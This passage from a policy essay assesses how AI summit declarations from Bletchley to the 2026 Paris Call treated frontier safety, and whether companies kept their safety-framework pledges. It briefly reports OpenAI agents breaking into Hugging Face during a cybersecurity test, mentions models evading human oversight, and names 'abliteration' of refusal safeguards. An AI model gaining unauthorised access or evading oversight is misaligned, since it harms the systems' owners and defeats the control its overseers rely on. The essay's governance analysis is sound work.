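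Two summits can't separate these explanations, because the host, the subject and the state of American diplomacy all changed between them. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, so the two signatures may not be independent evidence. At Bletchley, the United States and China both endorsed a strong statement on risk, but that summit involved 28 countries and a different American president. Measuring the trade-off would require knowing which governments had refused a particular stronger sentence, and hosts don't publish that.

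A host can also avoid part of the trade-off by issuing more than one text. Britain did this at Bletchley with its separate statement on safety testing. India did it with its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which had 25 endorsers, according to Singh and colleagues, compared with more than 90 for the declaration. India could have offered willing governments a similar side text on testing frontier models without losing any of the declaration's endorsers.

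## Does a commitment that leaves the declaration also lapse in practice?

Governments can drop a sentence from a declaration and still do the work it described. By 2026 an official could have argued that state institutes were testing models, companies had written their own safety policies and scientists were reviewing the evidence, so nobody needed to repeat those promises. If so, comparing declarations sentence by sentence mostly shows how governments draft them.

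The objection is a good one, and enough time has passed to test it against the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul. The companies' pledges are the easiest part to check because they had a deadline.

### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies originally made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, set risk thresholds, and halt any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The full text, as ETO reproduces it, has two further provisions that matter for judging delivery: it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and companies may change their approach but must explain the change, "including their reasons, through public updates".

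Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published a safety framework. Soon after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies, including xAI, which had published only a draft. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. METR did not count IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had covered only AI that runs on its devices. METR later added Nvidia, bringing the total to twelve of twenty signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published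 a framework by November 2025.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen companies on the pledge they had made to governments. Anthropic got the best mark, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, though Meta and xAI had published something. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites this tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

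Six of the sixteen companies missed the deadline, which fell on the day the Paris summit opened. The Paris statement can't have caused these failures, because the Seoul texts, the strongest in the series, were still the latest at that point.

The pledge probably had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes them as the inspiration for the Seoul pledge. Eight more companies published theirs within nine months of the summit, although some may also have been preparing for legislation.

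### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen months after Seoul, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had put all three central parts of the pledge into a published policy.

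Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is harsh for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would score 54%, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the low scores.

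Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that people could assess whether a threshold had been breached.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. In the next version it replaced those figures with "historical rates". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models.

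The researchers found no clear justification for these changes and cautioned that a company's public text may not match its internal practice. But the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes, so the lack of reasons appears to be a breach in itself.

### Did Google DeepMind break its pledge?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. TIME reported that 22 days later Google published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its testing. Google added details of specific evaluations on 28 April. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether the UK AI Security Institute was among them.

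On 29 August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter organised by PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI UK's web page for the letter now lists 63 signatories. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

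In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said Gemini 2.5 had gone through "rigorous safety checks", including some by the UK institute. The company told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after release, and it named three other outside testers.

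The complaint about testing is the weaker part of the letter. The Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment but to use outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and Google said it had run its own tests before release. The complaint about disclosure is fairer. Signatories had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their models. The promise has no deadline, so Google could argue that it eventually complied. But an explanation that comes five months after release, and only when a journalist asks, is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model. Google had called the release "experimental", which might have excused some delay, but it had also offered the model to all its free users.

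No one was responsible for settling the dispute over Google's compliance. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the British government for its assessment. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied.

Other companies had similar lapses. TIME noted that xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Nolan reported that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had singled out Google DeepMind because it was based in London.

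The people who signed the letter relied on the Seoul pledge fifteen months after the companies made it and six months after the Paris signatories had only "noted" it. The weaker Paris declaration did not stop outsiders from holding a company to the older promise, but it gave them no better definition of deployment and no official to appeal to.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that unilateral commitment. Five days earlier, India had announced the New Delhi pledges, which Anthropic had joined and which do not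 mention pausing.

In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Governments had acted slowly, in an "anti-regulatory political climate". And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

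The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. An assessor would have to record the promise to pause as dropped and the transparency promises as stronger.

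Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul pledge depends on how one reads the clause on changing approaches. Anthropic explained its change at length, as the clause requires, and Stelling and colleagues contrast its openness with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But on a strict reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but may not drop the promise to stop if it can't. The strict reading seems better, because otherwise a signatory could cancel any part of the pledge by publishing its reasons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's promises.

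This is the best evidence that weak government commitments affect what companies promise, but it isn't very strong. A company that wants to escape a promise has an interest in blaming governments. Anthropic also complained about the lack of progress at "the federal level" in the United States and did not mention the summits. The Paris and New Delhi texts may reflect the same political climate without having influenced Anthropic.

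The framework itself survived, and Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. By then, lawmakers had also adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Stelling and colleagues report that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. These rules gave the Seoul idea legal force, which no summit declaration had done, although companies still write the frameworks they must follow.

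### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. At Seoul, ministers planned joint testing work for such institutes, but the Paris and New Delhi texts do not include it.

The institutes and their network continued under new names, none of which includes the word "safety". Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The network, which ten countries had agreed at Seoul to launch, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

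Assessors disagreed about how much this mattered. The 2026 paper comparing the names of summits and institutes describes the British change as a retreat from safety, while Ó hÉigeartaigh still wanted to build a new safety process around the British and American institutes.

The British institute's actions after the change are better evidence than its name. Clark told parliament that the institute was in talks with all the major developers about how they were carrying out their frameworks. It also had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 2026 it helped run the call for open testing tools at New Delhi.

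The Gemini case also shows how little control the institute had, since Google decided when to hand over the model. The Bletchley statement on testing models before and after deployment was separate from the declaration. No summit declaration had ever given an institute the right to see a model before release, so the silence at Paris removed only a plan for joint work.

### The International AI Safety Report

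The scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads is the clearest case of work that continued without support from the declarations. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in late January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in February 2026. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi signatories mentioned the report in their declarations.

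The second edition also draws on research into whether companies keep their commitments, including METR's comparison of safety policies, SaferAI's scores and a study of companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Governments can therefore find much of the evidence on how the Seoul pledge turned out through a report they initiated.

So omitting the report from the declarations had no visible effect on whether it appeared, but may have affected what governments did with it. A declaration is one of the few places where dozens of governments could jointly accept a scientific finding, such as a warning about biological misuse. They did not do this for either edition, or jointly say what they would do about the findings.

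### What became of the ministers' thresholds?

Governments and companies were supposed to bring their work on thresholds to the same summit. The UK government explained in May 2024 that the companies would take advice from their home governments before publishing their frameworks. The companies would also align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, and the ministers would try to have their own proposals ready for the summit.

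Most of the companies brought something, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains or mentions a proposal from the ministers. A ministry could easily have published one unnoticed, because METR, The Midas Project and SaferAI all check companies, and the ministers had not appointed anyone to collect their own proposals. The safest conclusion is that neither declaration included a shared set of thresholds.

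Regulation did come to include thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the extracts in METR's comparison. California requires large developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess their models against them. The EU had endorsed the ministers' plan, and its code is the closest any endorser has come to following up on it. But both sets of rules let each company choose its own levels, whereas the ministers at Seoul had wanted to identify thresholds together.

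One innocent explanation for the lack of a common standard is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

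This would excuse governments for not agreeing on a number, but it is a poor reason to drop the subject, because a hard measurement problem that every developer faces is a good candidate for joint work. Without a common threshold, Google DeepMind can measure its risks against what competitors have released, and each company can point to the others when it relaxes its standards. Shared thresholds might not have prevented that, but outsiders could have compared each company with the same fixed level.

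### How far wording predicts delivery

| Work begun at Bletchley or Seoul | Later declarations | What happened | Did the silence make a visible difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Weakened at Paris and New Delhi | Continued and partly became law; some companies weakened their promises | Little |
| Safety institutes and network | Joint testing plans dropped at Paris | Continued under new names | None clear |
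| International AI Safety Report | Not mentioned at Paris or New Delhi | Continued, with a second full edition in 2026 | None on publication; possibly some on governments' response |
| Ministers' risk thresholds | Dropped at Paris | Changed into thresholds that each company sets; no shared set in later declarations | Probably |

The objection is right about most of this work. Testing, scientific assessment and company frameworks all continued after the Paris statement, despite what its text might have suggested. Strong wording was also an unreliable sign of delivery, since several companies missed the Seoul deadline before any later text had weakened it. Whether commitments are kept has to be checked directly, as the G7 Research Group does.

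Whether work continued seems to have depended more on who was responsible for it than on the declaration's wording. The institutes had staff, and the report had a chair and a team of writers. Each company was on a public list alongside competitors that had published. The thresholds plan belonged jointly to 27 governments and the EU, with no secretariat or named lead, so when the sentence disappeared from the declaration, it was nobody's job to continue the work.

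That pattern rests on only four cases, and later declarations weakened or dropped the wording in all of them. With no case in which governments kept the wording for comparison, the thresholds plan might have faded even if the Paris signatories had repeated it word for word. The pattern still gives assessors a reason to ask, when a commitment is dropped, whether anyone outside the summit is responsible for the work. The omission is much more worrying if nobody is.

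## Did the leaders' texts of autumn 2026 bring frontier safety back?

The New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI. Seven months later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which deals only with that subject. Seven weeks after that, on 9 November 2026, some governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Both texts are outside the summit series, and far fewer governments signed them than endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

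Both texts name risks that the last two summit declarations had omitted, so in that sense frontier safety did come back. The commitments to act on those risks are limited, though. In September the leaders mostly told others what to do. In November governments and companies made promises of their own, but they left out the Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds and hedged several of those they did make.

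### The months before

Political leaders had met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, and the Paris meeting was partly a follow-up, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies later signed the Paris Call.

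The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but they did not mention either company. Two days after they published the call, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council. France held the council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned the session about frontier-model capabilities that nobody had anticipated, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*.

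### What the leaders asked for in September

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland first among its names. It asks companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

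The September call asks for mandatory testing, which none of the four summit declarations did. Even so, it contains no commitments under the G7 Research Group's rules, because the signatories only "call for" others to act. The second request covers the governments they control, but they addressed it to governments in general and never wrote that "we will" do any of it.

The word "mandatory" is also odd here. The leaders asked companies to write protocols that make testing mandatory, but a company can cancel its own rules. Several signatories run governments that could propose a law on testing, and they could have said they would do so.

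The call is better designed than the Bletchley text in one respect. It aims to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This partly addresses India's argument that most countries worry first about access. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed, but India did not.

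Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan among the absentees. She counted 21 countries and the Commission, whereas the Finnish list has 20. She may have counted leaders rather than countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or another country may have joined overnight. France's absence got its own headline in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

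### What the Paris Call's signatories promised

President Macron's office, the Élysée, then published France's own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), after a meeting of about 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. Its stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", so the signatories presented safety partly as a way of getting more people to use AI. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios had said much the same about trust.

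The risks they named are still those of 2023 and 2024. They wanted evaluations to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also listed risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The Call mixes promises with looser statements, often within a single paragraph. The table separates them, using the wording in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

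| Subject | Who | Verb | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | "are committed to establishing" | No date |
| Publishing evaluation findings in a shared format | All | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Compliance with safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
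| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No deadline |
| Independent evaluation of models | Developers | "commit to" support | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Means of shutting a model down | Developers | "commit to implement" | No stated trigger |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | No date |
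| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Not a commitment |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All | "recognize the value" | Not a commitment |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Not a commitment |
| Internal monitoring and red-teaming | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Not a commitment |

Seven of the eleven rows are commitments, a much higher proportion than in the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration. Some are also easy to check. By the Geneva summit, anyone will be able to see whether a public repository of evaluation findings exists and whether each government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower promise is the only one of the seven that governments made separately from the companies and researchers.

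The shutdown promise looks like the companies' firmest commitment. It applies "during training and internal use" as well as after release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. But the companies promised only to have a way of stopping a model and did not say when they would use it, whereas the Seoul pledge had tied stopping to a risk threshold. A developer could therefore leave a dangerous model running without breaking the Paris Call, as long as it had installed the shutdown mechanism.

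The promise also covers only operations "within their control". Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and run copies that the developer cannot switch off. The Call mentions "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they promised nothing about it. Matt Clifford had called open models one of the hardest questions left over from Bletchley, and three years later the signatories had still not agreed what to do about them.

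Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", "as appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could comply without changing anything. The Seoul pledge had a similar hedge, and another dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be just as hard to settle.

The commitment on incident reporting is weaker than it first appears. The section opens with all the signatories "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but this doesn't specify any action. The more detailed text that follows says only that they "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". An assessor therefore can't mark signatories down for not doing these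 things.

Press accounts blurred these distinctions, as they had after Seoul. ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, and that governments "plan" to open whistleblower channels. In the text, governments committed to the channels but only recognised a need to clarify responsibility. The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security* reported Macron as saying he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. One of these was better sharing of alerts, on which the signatories committed to the least.

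### Against Bletchley and Seoul

In the next table, "restored" means that a subject disappeared from the summit declarations and later came back with at least as much force as when governments last included it.

| Subject | Earlier wording | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or catastrophic risk named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Bletchley) | Weakened: "serious risks to safety and security" | Restored, with weapons and cyberattacks as examples |
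| Loss of control named | Models that "evade human oversight" (Seoul) | Restored less directly: AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Restored |
| Testing | Ministers "plan" joint work through state institutes (Seoul) | Requested, not promised | Restored, with a stronger verb |
| Risk thresholds | Ministers "plan" to identify them (Seoul) | Weakened: mentioned as a reason to convene states | Still absent |
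| Shared scientific assessment | "Resolve" to advance future reports on AI risk (Seoul) | Weakened: a request for wider access to expertise | Replaced by a promise to publish evaluation findings |
| Company accountability | "Reaffirming the particular responsibility of developers" (Seoul) | Requested, not promised | Strengthened: developers make commitments themselves |
| Trustworthiness | "Resolve to work together" to ensure it (Bletchley) | Absent | Absent |

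The Paris Call's rating in the severe risk row is debatable. The Call refers to "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks" but does not use the word "catastrophic", which appears in the Bletchley Declaration. "Restored" still seems fair because the Call names weapons and cyberattacks.

Risk thresholds are the clearest gap. The Seoul ministers planned to identify them. The September text called for an institution that would convene states over a threshold, so its signatories at least assumed that somebody would define one. The Paris Call, signed in November, does not mention thresholds, although Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. The September text also called for "mandatory" testing, whereas the Paris Call has evaluation "where appropriate" and only a possible cooperation mechanism in place of an international institution.

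This doesn't necessarily mean that the five governments changed their minds. A government can easily make a request, whereas the November text had to be something that companies would sign too. A looser promise from OpenAI may be worth more than a strict request that OpenAI never answered. Still, the text could easily have included, beside the sentence on whistleblowers, one in which governments alone committed to work on thresholds.

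The Call credits the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the September call, among other efforts, with having "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. That wording is warmer than "note", the word used in the 2025 Paris statement, but the Call doesn't renew any of the earlier promises. It also doesn't mention Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' plan or the International AI Safety Report.

People who judge these texts by how they address harm from existing systems have less to welcome. Neither autumn text uses the word "trustworthy", and neither mentions discrimination, privacy, surveillance or jobs. The September call says AI should follow international law. Governments also recognised a need for clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage, and if they act on it, this would help victims whatever kind of system caused the damage. The Paris Call doesn't mention human rights, whereas the Bletchley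 governments at least referred to them.

France's position changed markedly from the previous year. Macron's envoy to the 2025 summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and the statement France drafted for the summit left them out. In November 2026 Macron hosted the signing of a text that names loss of control, and he warned of "real risks to our collective security".

According to ABC Color, the French presidency also claimed that no previous declaration had gathered commitments from companies to a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates the Paris Call's novelty, because companies had made their own commitments at Seoul, and ten had joined governments in the separate statement on testing at Bletchley.

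### Six governments or nine?

Official copies of the Paris Call differ on who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported six that evening, as did BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

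The nine on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the Élysée's list of participants in ABC Color. Dutch officials may therefore have counted everyone who attended, or worked from a list of expected signatories. The United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone may also have signed after the other sources were compiled, since the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", according to the Canadian copy. Six is the safer number until one of those three governments confirms that it signed.

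The company lists also differ, with ten names in the Canadian copy and one of them, Sakana AI, missing from the Dutch copy. In the Dutch and French copies, the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy does not include "verification". Although the word is in an introductory sentence and commits nobody to anything, some governments had asked in September for an institution that could enable verification, so an assessor would want to know which copy is final.

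Whether Britain signed in November matters most to the argument about earlier texts, because Britain had made the same choice as the United States over the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. Neither country signed the September call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the November meeting, but the United States did not sign. If the Dutch list is right, Britain broke with Washington on frontier safety, while the Canadian list would mean that the two countries made the same choice again.

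The British and Japanese leaders' later remarks don't settle whether the texts brought frontier safety back. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and wanted to put AI high on the agenda of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchange between countries on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Burnham's position would fit a government that supports the Paris Call equally as well as one that would rather lead its own process.

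China, Google and Meta did not sign. Five of the ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had already made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Mistral had missed that pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework. The European Commission had signed in September, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* pointed out that the list of participants in November included no official EU representative. This absence is odd because the text is about common evaluation, and the EU already has a code of practice on the subject.

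### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) thought the leaders' texts brought frontier safety back. Stanciuc reported that it also found the Call lacks teeth, and her article's summary adds that there are "no shared risk limits".

CeSIA's earlier campaigning suggests what it would count as a strong commitment. Its executive director, Segerie (2026), describes himself in *CV Segerie 2026* as the initiator of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders backed that appeal in September 2025, and they wanted governments to reach agreement by the end of 2026. Segerie said at the time that if nations could not agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)). The Paris Call fails by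 that standard because it prohibits no use or behaviour of AI. It also did not bring governments much closer to the agreement the campaign wanted, with less than two months left before the deadline.

The Canadian copy of the text lists four civil-society signatories: LawZero, the research organisation led by Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute. This is a change from the four summit declarations, which only governments and intergovernmental bodies endorsed. However, the Dutch copy omits all four groups, and Stanciuc describes LawZero as a supporter rather than a signatory.

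SaferAI's signature is the most informative of these because the group had judged the companies severely, giving low marks to even the best of their safety frameworks. An organisation that thinks companies' existing promises are poor might reasonably sign a text that promises common evaluation standards and public findings. SaferAI, which assesses companies' risk management, might also gain from the Call's encouragement of independent evaluation. That is no reason to assume bad faith, but SaferAI and LawZero will now be judging a declaration they endorsed.

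Someone can support the Call and still think it is toothless. It has more commitments on frontier safety than any summit text since Seoul, but nobody can enforce them. Libnanews noted that the Élysée's communiqué set out neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how far they would work without the United States and China.

Olson's demands after the 2025 summit offer a rough measure of the Paris Call. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, she wrote that a serious text would have required companies to test new systems before release and share the results. It would also have set a deadline for binding international law and capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. The Paris Call partly meets the demand on testing, because its signatories promised to publish some findings and developers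 promised to accept some outside evaluation. It contains neither the deadline nor the thresholds.

One clause could give the Call some force. In it, all the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. This adds a public promise to an existing duty where a government has set such standards, but elsewhere signatories have nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the US government, whose authorities are best placed to oversee them, sent its treasury secretary to the meeting but did not sign.

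## Does criticism change what governments sign next?

Critics complained in 2025 that the Paris statement ignored severe risks from AI, and in 2026 France hosted the signing of a text that named those risks. This is only weak evidence that the criticism had an effect, because governments had good reason to name the risks anyway after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How scholars test for influence

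Political scientists who study environmental treaties have the same problem. Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell proposed a test in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), under which, roughly, a group has influence when it deliberately passes information to negotiators and they then act differently than they otherwise would have. To show this, a researcher needs to know what the group did, what access it had, whether a text or a government's position moved towards what it wanted, and what would probably have happened without it. Many studies establish only the first two, but a group can be active and have access without changing the outcome.

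In *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations and interviewed officials to find out what makes lobbying work. They found that influence depends largely on groups giving officials information they need in return for access. The survey relies on self-reports, and a group can easily overrate its own importance. The finding also comes from international organisations with permanent staff, whereas the AI summits have no secretariat, so a group that has won the trust of British officials has to start again with French ones.

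Evidence that criticism influenced a summit text would be good if a group published a demand before the drafting and had a known way to reach the drafters, and the text changed to match the demand in some distinctive detail. The evidence would be stronger if the other likely causes would not explain that detail. An official's account of why a sentence was added would be stronger evidence than all of this, but governments rarely give one.

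### The Paris draft before and after the leak

The leaked Paris draft allows the cleanest comparison, because the version of 30 January 2025 and the final text of 11 February are both public. Transformer printed the first, and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the second. Between them, the drafters made these changes:

- "XX countries" became "over 100 countries".
- The dates of the summit changed format.
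- "SDGs" became "Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)".
- The Council of Europe gained a capital letter.
- The paragraphs gained numbers, and a list of signatories followed them.

The rest of the text is the same, including the mistakes. In both versions, the signatories want to study jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories". If nobody corrected "though" to "through", it is unlikely that anybody reconsidered the paragraph on safety.

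The copy of the statement that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February contains a claim about "mapping" areas of AI governance that is in neither the January draft nor the final text. Either negotiators added the claim and removed it within days, or two versions were in circulation. In both cases, the change was unrelated to frontier safety.

The drafters made no concessions to the critics or to the Americans. Herbie Bradley had warned that the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might keep the United States from signing, but all three stayed in the text. The French hosts apparently considered it finished. They also had little room to change it, because the EU's member states had approved it on 6 February and would have had to be asked again about any real amendment.

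This is strong evidence that criticism in the last week doesn't change a declaration, but much weaker evidence about criticism that reaches the host months earlier.

### Who got the "equal seat"?

Signatories of the October 2023 open letter asked for affected workers and communities to have an equal seat at the table. Seoul's organisers then made inclusivity one of the summit's three aims, but invited far fewer civil-society bodies than had been invited to Bletchley. By contrast, France invited more than 1,000 people to the Paris summit and supported two public consultations beforehand. The Paris declaration's signatories recognised "the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on AI governance.

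The strongest candidate for civil society influence on a declaration's wording before 2026 came from the consultations. Nick Moës, whose organisation The Future Society helped to run them, told Transformer that the observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations his group had received. The recommendations came before the declaration and had a known route to the host, and the observatory is in the text. But the French government might well have set up the same observatory without consulting anyone, because it wanted huge investments in AI, which would need a lot of electricity, and the observatory's partner, the International Energy Agency, has its headquarters in Paris.

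Civil society gained more access in November 2026. ABC Color reported that civil society representatives attended the meeting that produced the Paris Call, and the Canadian copy of the text lists four groups as signatories. None of the four is a trade union or represents people refused a benefit by an automated system, although the 2023 letter called for seats for both.

The exchange that Tallberg and colleagues describe would explain which groups were admitted. Governments and companies were writing about how to evaluate frontier models, and two of the four groups, SaferAI and LawZero, know something about that. A union knows what happens when a warehouse installs a scheduling algorithm, but the drafters had no use for that knowledge in this text.

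Meanwhile, hosts had begun to use "inclusion" differently, and in New Delhi it mostly meant that poorer countries should have access to AI. The same idea dominated a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, where the prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The demand for access is reasonable, but it comes from governments, and a government can win access for its country without giving its own workers any say.

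### Risk thresholds, from Seoul to the Paris Call

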